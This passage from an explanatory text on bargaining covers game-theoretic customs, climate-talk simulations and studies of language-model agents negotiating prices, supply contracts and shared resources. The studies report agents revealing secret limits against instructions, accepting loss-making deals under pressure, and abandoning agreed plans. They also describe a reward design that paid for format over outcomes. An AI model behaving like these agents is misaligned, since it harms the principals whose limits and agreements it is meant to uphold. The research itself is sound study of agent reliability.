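With a custom of 9 and 1, the player who gets 9 gives way when more than 11 percent of the sampled demands are too high. With 5 and 5, the threshold is 20 percent. If each player samples 20 demands and 1 percent of all demands are one unit too high, a sample contains enough mistakes to make a player give way about once in 1,000 times under the unequal custom, but only about once in 700,000 times under the equal one. In the very long run, the groups therefore spend most of their time at the equal split.

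This resembles Nash's smoothing argument, because the player with more to lose is quicker to give way. If the groups differ in their fallbacks but are equally well informed, the most stable custom is close to the Nash solution. A group that samples more past bargains than the other is harder to sway and gets a larger share.

A custom spares people from guessing what a stranger will demand, but it can't adapt to private limits. A customary price therefore prevents the same worthwhile deals as a fixed price.

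Agreement is harder to reach when many players must agree. In *A Bargaining Game Analysis of International Climate Negotiations*, Smead, Sandler and colleagues simulated countries that each demand a share of a limited emissions total. Each country expects the others to repeat their average past demand and chooses its best reply. If their demands exceed the limit by more than any one country could cut alone, each goes back to its full emissions and the talks collapse.

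With eight equal countries and a target of halving emissions, about 20 percent of the simulated talks succeeded. The success rate was 61 percent when two of the eight countries accounted for two thirds of emissions, because the outcome then depended mostly on those two.

Modest opening demands also helped. In a group where two large countries produced half of all emissions, 29 percent of talks succeeded when no country committed to an early cut. If the six smaller countries first committed to a 20 percent cut, the success rate rose to 71 percent. The same commitment by the two large countries raised it to 55 percent. But if the large countries also raised the minimum share they would accept in return for their early cut, only 24 percent of talks succeeded.

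## Language-model agents bargaining with hidden limits

Most of the learning agents described so far had a fixed set of moves, such as naming a demand or responding to a price. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also argue, bluff and promise. A developer gives the model its goal and limit in ordinary language, and it bargains by writing messages and making offers. Whether it stays within the limit and keeps it secret depends on how well it follows those instructions while the other side pushes for better terms.

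Newer models have replaced all those in the experiments below, so the exact rates are out of date. Comparisons between weaker and stronger models still show which failures were already disappearing as models improved.

### Closing deals and dividing the surplus

Bergemann and colleagues held a tournament among five models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Every model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. There was room for agreement on 400 of the items and none on the other 200.

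Each agent knew its own limit and could look up the item's highest and lowest past prices. The seller posted an asking price, and the two agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. They used fixed commands to make an offer, accept one or quit, and could also send messages. Only the commands were binding, so mentioning a price in a message did not commit an agent to it. Every agent had instructions never to accept a loss, along with recommended tactics such as an aggressive opening offer.

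The table shows how often each model closed a deal when one was possible, and its average share of the surplus in the deals it closed.

| Model | Deals closed as buyer | Surplus share as buyer | Deals closed as seller | Surplus share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
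| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

The agents missed only about 6 percent of worthwhile deals, but their task was fairly easy. For a Craigslist item listed at $100, the seller's limit could be anything from $30 to $45 and the buyer's anything from $20 to $105. A fixed price of $45 would be acceptable to every seller and would secure 89 percent of the worthwhile deals and 98 percent of the surplus. Although the agents did not know these ranges, private limits put so little of the surplus at risk that the high deal rates are weak evidence about harder cases.

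The most successful model, o3, started with high demands and then conceded quickly. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its limit on average, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. In each round, it then gave up an average of 55 percent of the remaining distance to its limit. With a limit of 50, a seller that followed these averages exactly would ask 152, then 96, then 71. The high opening left room to find out what each buyer would pay, and the quick concessions kept most negotiations from ending without a deal.

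Conceding quickly did not help buyers close deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share of the surplus, yet it also closed the fewest deals. Its negotiations were also the shortest on average, but that average includes talks that ended without a deal, so it may partly reflect early quitting.

These patterns do not show that a high opening causes success. Only o3 opened so high, and it differs from the other models in many other ways. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well by conceding slowly, although it closed slightly fewer deals. A better test would give one model several opening prices and compare the results.

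Sellers got 63 percent of the surplus on average in this tournament, perhaps because they named the first price. Sellers do not always have this advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models bargained with copies of themselves over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. Several of the models often revealed their limit early when they played the seller, despite instructions not to.

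The small models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied each side's alternatives and time pressure, but GPT-4o-mini's typical price stayed at $225,000 in all six variations that included details of the house. They concluded that better models do not negotiate better. The four models they tested are too similar to support such a broad claim, and the large differences in the tournament contradict it.

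When two models bargain, the result depends on both of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, therefore replaced one side with a program whose rules they knew, and tested 13 models against it in 1,800 bargains each. The program had a hidden limit, level of urgency and bargaining style. Twelve of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals. Their shares of the surplus, counting failures as zero, ranged from 52 to 69 percent. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19 percent, less than half as much as a simple program that moved 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

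Knowing the rules also let Zhang and colleagues calculate a near-optimal strategy and test what kept the models from matching it. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds for the program's hidden traits closed only 1 percent of the gap, and telling it the true traits closed the rest. So this model's main obstacle was the uncertainty that remained even with exact odds. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the true traits, so its main problem was using the information.

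All 13 models got less of the surplus, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, when the program's messages gave honest hints about its bargaining style than when they gave almost none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and hostile ones made their play less steady. The models' estimates of the program's hidden traits also did not improve over ten rounds, although each offer gave them more evidence.

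### Slow agreement on supply contracts

Most business contracts set more than a price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over both quantity and total payment. The seller can produce each unit for 30 and the buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely.

If demand is high, the best contract is for 80 units, which are worth about 4,560 to the buyer and cost the seller 2,400. If demand is low, the best contract is for 40 units, which are worth about 2,160 to the buyer and cost the seller 1,200. Demand, which only the buyer knows, therefore determines the most the buyer can pay. In either case some price would benefit both sides, but a buyer with high demand may want to pretend that demand is low.

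In the main test, nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and secured 95.4 percent of the first-best surplus, ignoring the cost of delay. The results varied with the strength of the model:

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of first best, ignoring delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
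| Strongest: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Middle: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the lost surplus came from contracts with poor terms, such as the wrong quantity. Missed agreements reduced surplus by only about 1.1 percent of the first best.

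The model's strength mattered more for efficiency than the type of buyer, who made the first offer or how patient the two sides were. But these four factors together explained only 7 percent of the variation in efficiency between negotiations, so a model's strength is a poor predictor of how efficient any single negotiation will be.

The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. When the buyer goes first in that equilibrium, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller goes first, it makes an offer that suits a buyer with high demand. A buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round.

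Real agents in the buyer's role opened much as the theory predicts, asking for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who opened offered about 60 units on average, halfway between the best quantities for high and low demand. That amount is wrong for either level of demand, so the two sides needed more rounds to correct it.

How much this delay matters depends on how much value a deal loses each round. Liang and Xu told the agents that this loss would be between 10 and 60 percent, depending on the setting and the side. After these losses, the agents kept 66 percent of the first best, compared with 96 percent in the benchmark. Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds on average, kept 51 percent. But a round of messages between two programs takes only seconds, so Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test.

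The stated cost of delay also affected how buyers and sellers split the surplus, though less than it should have in theory. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, buyers should have got about 13 percent of the surplus, but they got 40 percent. When the seller was much less patient, buyers should have got about 91 percent, but they got 71 percent. The agents seem to have been drawn towards an equal split, as people often are.

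A company could instruct its agent to act as if delay cost more or less than it does. Liang and Xu tested this for companies that would actually lose 10 percent per round. For sellers, stating the true cost worked best on average with all nine models. For buyers, five models earned more when their instructions overstated the cost. These gains are probably overestimated, because each comes from picking the best of three noisy averages. The other agent was also given the stated cost as a fact, whereas a real opponent would have little reason to believe it.

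Bargaining with a copy of itself can give a misleading picture of a model's skill. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, the division changed considerably:

| Model | Share as buyer against its copy | Share as buyer against the other two | Share as seller against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

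Qwen3-Max did worst overall against the other two models. It looked like an exceptional buyer only when it bargained with itself, because it was an unusually soft seller.

Among models from the same company, the stronger one seems to get better terms. GPT-5.2 got a larger share than GPT-5-mini in either role, and Liang and Xu describe a similar result from Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings without human involvement. All the agents were versions of Claude, and the more capable ones sold for more and bought for less. The results for Qwen3-Max suggest that this advantage may not hold between models from different companies.

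### Deals that lose money

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, each model accepted a loss-making deal in less than 1 percent of the cases where there was room for agreement. When there was no room, buyers still avoided such deals, but some sellers accepted them.

Nearly all of these failures occurred when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss in 11.5 percent of the bargains with no room for agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. The published rates imply that neither model sold at a loss to any other buyer in such bargains. Both had instructions to calculate their gain before accepting, which only requires comparing two numbers, so pressure from a persistent buyer is a more likely explanation than difficulty with the arithmetic.

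Of the 138 loss-making supply contracts in Liang and Xu's study, 109 had a buyer paying more than the goods were likely to bring in. Arithmetic is a more likely cause of these mistakes, because a seller can find its cost by multiplying the quantity by 30, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell when demand is uncertain.

For example, a buyer expecting to sell about 40 units might pay 2,500 for 60. It would earn only about 2,400 from resale and lose about 100. The seller would gain 700, so their joint surplus would still be positive, and that measure alone would not show the buyer's loss.

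GPT-4o-mini accounted for many of these contracts. When it negotiated with itself, 36 percent of negotiations ended in a loss for one side, compared with 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and only 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest group. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one of the three that can reason step by step before answering, but it is also the newest, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

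Newer models did better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. When no terms fit both sides' limits, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and the other did so once in 600 bargains. Some still came close to making one. GLM-5.1, for example, sometimes offered terms worse than its own limit and avoided a loss only because the program didn't accept them.

Separate software could block such deals by checking the agent's gain before an acceptance takes effect. This is easy when the limit is a single price, but for a supply contract the software would also need a good forecast of demand. Valuation is harder still in games with many goods. In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), agents traded resources in a complex board game. Transcripts show that they sometimes priced ships, which players use as currency in auctions, above the value set by the rules.

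### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain better. The models have 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

In the first stage, the small models learned to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and the small models trained on selected transcripts to produce each next move from the conversation so far. In the second stage, a small model bargained against GPT-4.1 eight times over the same item with the same limits. Training then made moves from the better-rewarded attempts more likely and moves from the worse ones less likely.

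The two stages had opposite effects. The table shows three results against GPT-4.1:

| | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals closed by Qwen3-14B as seller | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| Surplus share of Qwen3-8B as buyer | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| Loss-making sales by Qwen3-8B without room | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. It raised their share of the surplus in every test, including those against o3-mini, which played no part in training, but it usually made them miss more deals. The exception was Qwen3-8B as a buyer, which had closed only about half of its possible deals before training. Imitation improved both its deal rate and its terms.

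Multiplying the deal rate by the share of the surplus won in each deal gives a rough measure of the overall effect. By this measure, Qwen3-14B got about 38 percent of the available surplus as a seller before training. After imitation it got better terms, at most 68 percent of the surplus in each deal, but it reached a deal only half the time, so its overall share fell to at most 34 percent.

The reward system helps to explain the second stage. A model's score for the outcome of a bargain was its share of the surplus, between 0 and 1, or 0 if there was no deal. As a seller, Qwen3-14B scored higher by closing almost every deal at a 40 percent share than by holding out and failing half of the time, so its training produced roughly the behavior that the reward favored.

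That cannot explain what happened to Qwen3-8B as a buyer. After imitation it got about 28 percent of the available surplus. After the second stage its share of each deal was 20 percent, so it would have been worse off even if it had closed every deal. One possible reason is that a model could earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 reward points by using commands correctly and avoiding inconsistent offers, regardless of the outcome.

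The reward also failed to discourage losses. Suppose a seller with a limit of 50 faces a buyer who will pay no more than 45. The seller gets an outcome score of 0 whether it correctly walks away or wrongly accepts 45, and either choice can earn full marks for consistency. Bergemann and colleagues propose adding an explicit penalty for loss-making deals and training against several opponents instead of one.

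This was a small pilot study, and the larger model almost never sold at a loss at any stage. Still, it shows how easily a reward can damage an agent's judgement about when to walk away. Guy and colleagues' reward for closing the gap between demands has a similar weakness.

### Talking before drawing on a common pool

In the price and supply negotiations, a deal took effect as soon as one side accepted the other's offer. In Yao and colleagues' common-pool game, the two agents instead exchange up to five messages each and then simultaneously buy resources for their private projects. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, both earn nothing in that round. This makes it a demand game with several goods and a conversation beforehand.

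Yao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing over 720 four-round games. They used only situations that each model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects, so the difficulty lay in coordinating with a partner. The agents overdrew the pool in 16 percent of rounds.

To measure the value of talk, they had each model play a copy of itself with and without messages. Joint efficiency in the table is the pair's combined reward as a share of the highest possible:

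| Conflict between the agents' plans | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Overdrawn rounds without talk | Overdrawn rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78% | 31% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67% | 19% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 39% | 9% |

Talk helped even when both agents could carry out their best plans at once. There could be several such plans, and the agents still had to choose compatible ones.

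The benefit was much smaller in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations. When they allowed only numerical offers, agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent and efficiency from 95.4 to 92.8 percent. The rules probably explain the difference, because agents that take turns making offers can find an agreement through the offers themselves, while agents that act at the same time can only guess what the other will do unless they talk first.

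Agents might still fail because they reveal too little about their projects. Yao and colleagues tested this with one pairing, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, by showing both agents all the projects before they talked. Overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent of rounds, and joint efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent. But the agents did not find the best joint plan more often. The rate went from 52.9 to 50.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

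One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stick with an early proposal. In the main experiment, agents often found a plan that fitted within the pool but earned less than they could have. When they faced the same situation again, they repeated the inferior plan 29 percent of the time. They did this more often with the same partner than when one agent lost its memory between rounds. When Yao and colleagues showed both agents in one pairing all the projects, the agents found a workable plan early and stopped looking, and the repetition rate rose from 23 to 47 percent.

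Some agents also accepted the first proposal they heard, often before either agent had described its projects. In the first round of games where the projects stayed the same, agents followed a fifth of such proposals exactly, and about two in five of those led to a result below the best available.

Another shortcut was to split resources equally by reflex. In one game, an agent explained that 6 units of stone would let it run a project twice and earn 18 points. Its partner also wanted 6 of the 10 units, so they settled on 5 each. This avoided a clash but lost part of the possible reward, because a project needs a complete set of resources. Agents took equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Such wasteful splits were much rarer when agents could see all the projects, presumably because they could tell what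 they would lose.

Simple instructions had mixed effects. In 20 strong-conflict games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, telling the agents to begin by sharing their project details reduced overdraws from 29 to 18 percent of rounds and raised the rate of best outcomes from 21 to 29 percent. Telling them to think carefully about each other's goals lowered the rate of best outcomes to 16 percent.

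### Agreements that agents fail to carry out

Agents in the common-pool game sometimes agreed on a good plan and then didn't follow it. In one game, agent B proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A. A accepted and bought exactly that. When B's turn came to buy, it worked out a new plan from scratch in its private notes. With 10 wood instead of 8, it could run its best project twice and earn 18 points instead of 9. B bought 2 stone and 10 wood. This brought the total to 12 wood when the pool held only 10, so both agents earned nothing.

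B had no reason to break this agreement on purpose, because buying 10 wood was certain to overdraw the pool if A kept its side. In its notes, B considered how much stone A might take but never mentioned the 2 wood it had itself offered. Yao and colleagues call this proposer amnesia. In other games, an agent remembered the agreement but dropped it after noticing a plan that seemed to offer a higher reward.

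Yao and colleagues had another language model read all the transcripts, and it found abandoned commitments in 17 percent of rounds. The rate was 42 percent in overdrawn rounds and 7 percent in rounds with the best joint result. The labels are approximate, though they agreed reasonably well with human judgements on a sample of 40 rounds, and they do not prove that the abandoned commitments caused the overdraws.

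Telling agents more about each other does little to solve this problem. When both agents could see all the projects, the rate of abandoned commitments fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. A more direct remedy would be to record what the agents agree to and reject any purchase that breaks the agreement. This would have prevented B's mistake, but Yao and colleagues did not test it.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested related software that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before passing it on. Two models bargained 30 times under each condition. In free conversation, they reached agreement in about 97 and 93 percent of trials. With a fixed format for offers and replies, both reached 100 percent, an improvement of only one or two bargains in 30. Adding the software made the results less variable.

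Even a fixed format that makes agreements binding cannot make agents state their true limits. Albayaydh and Zhao also had the models bid in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy, because a winner's own bid does not affect the price it pays. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly only once.
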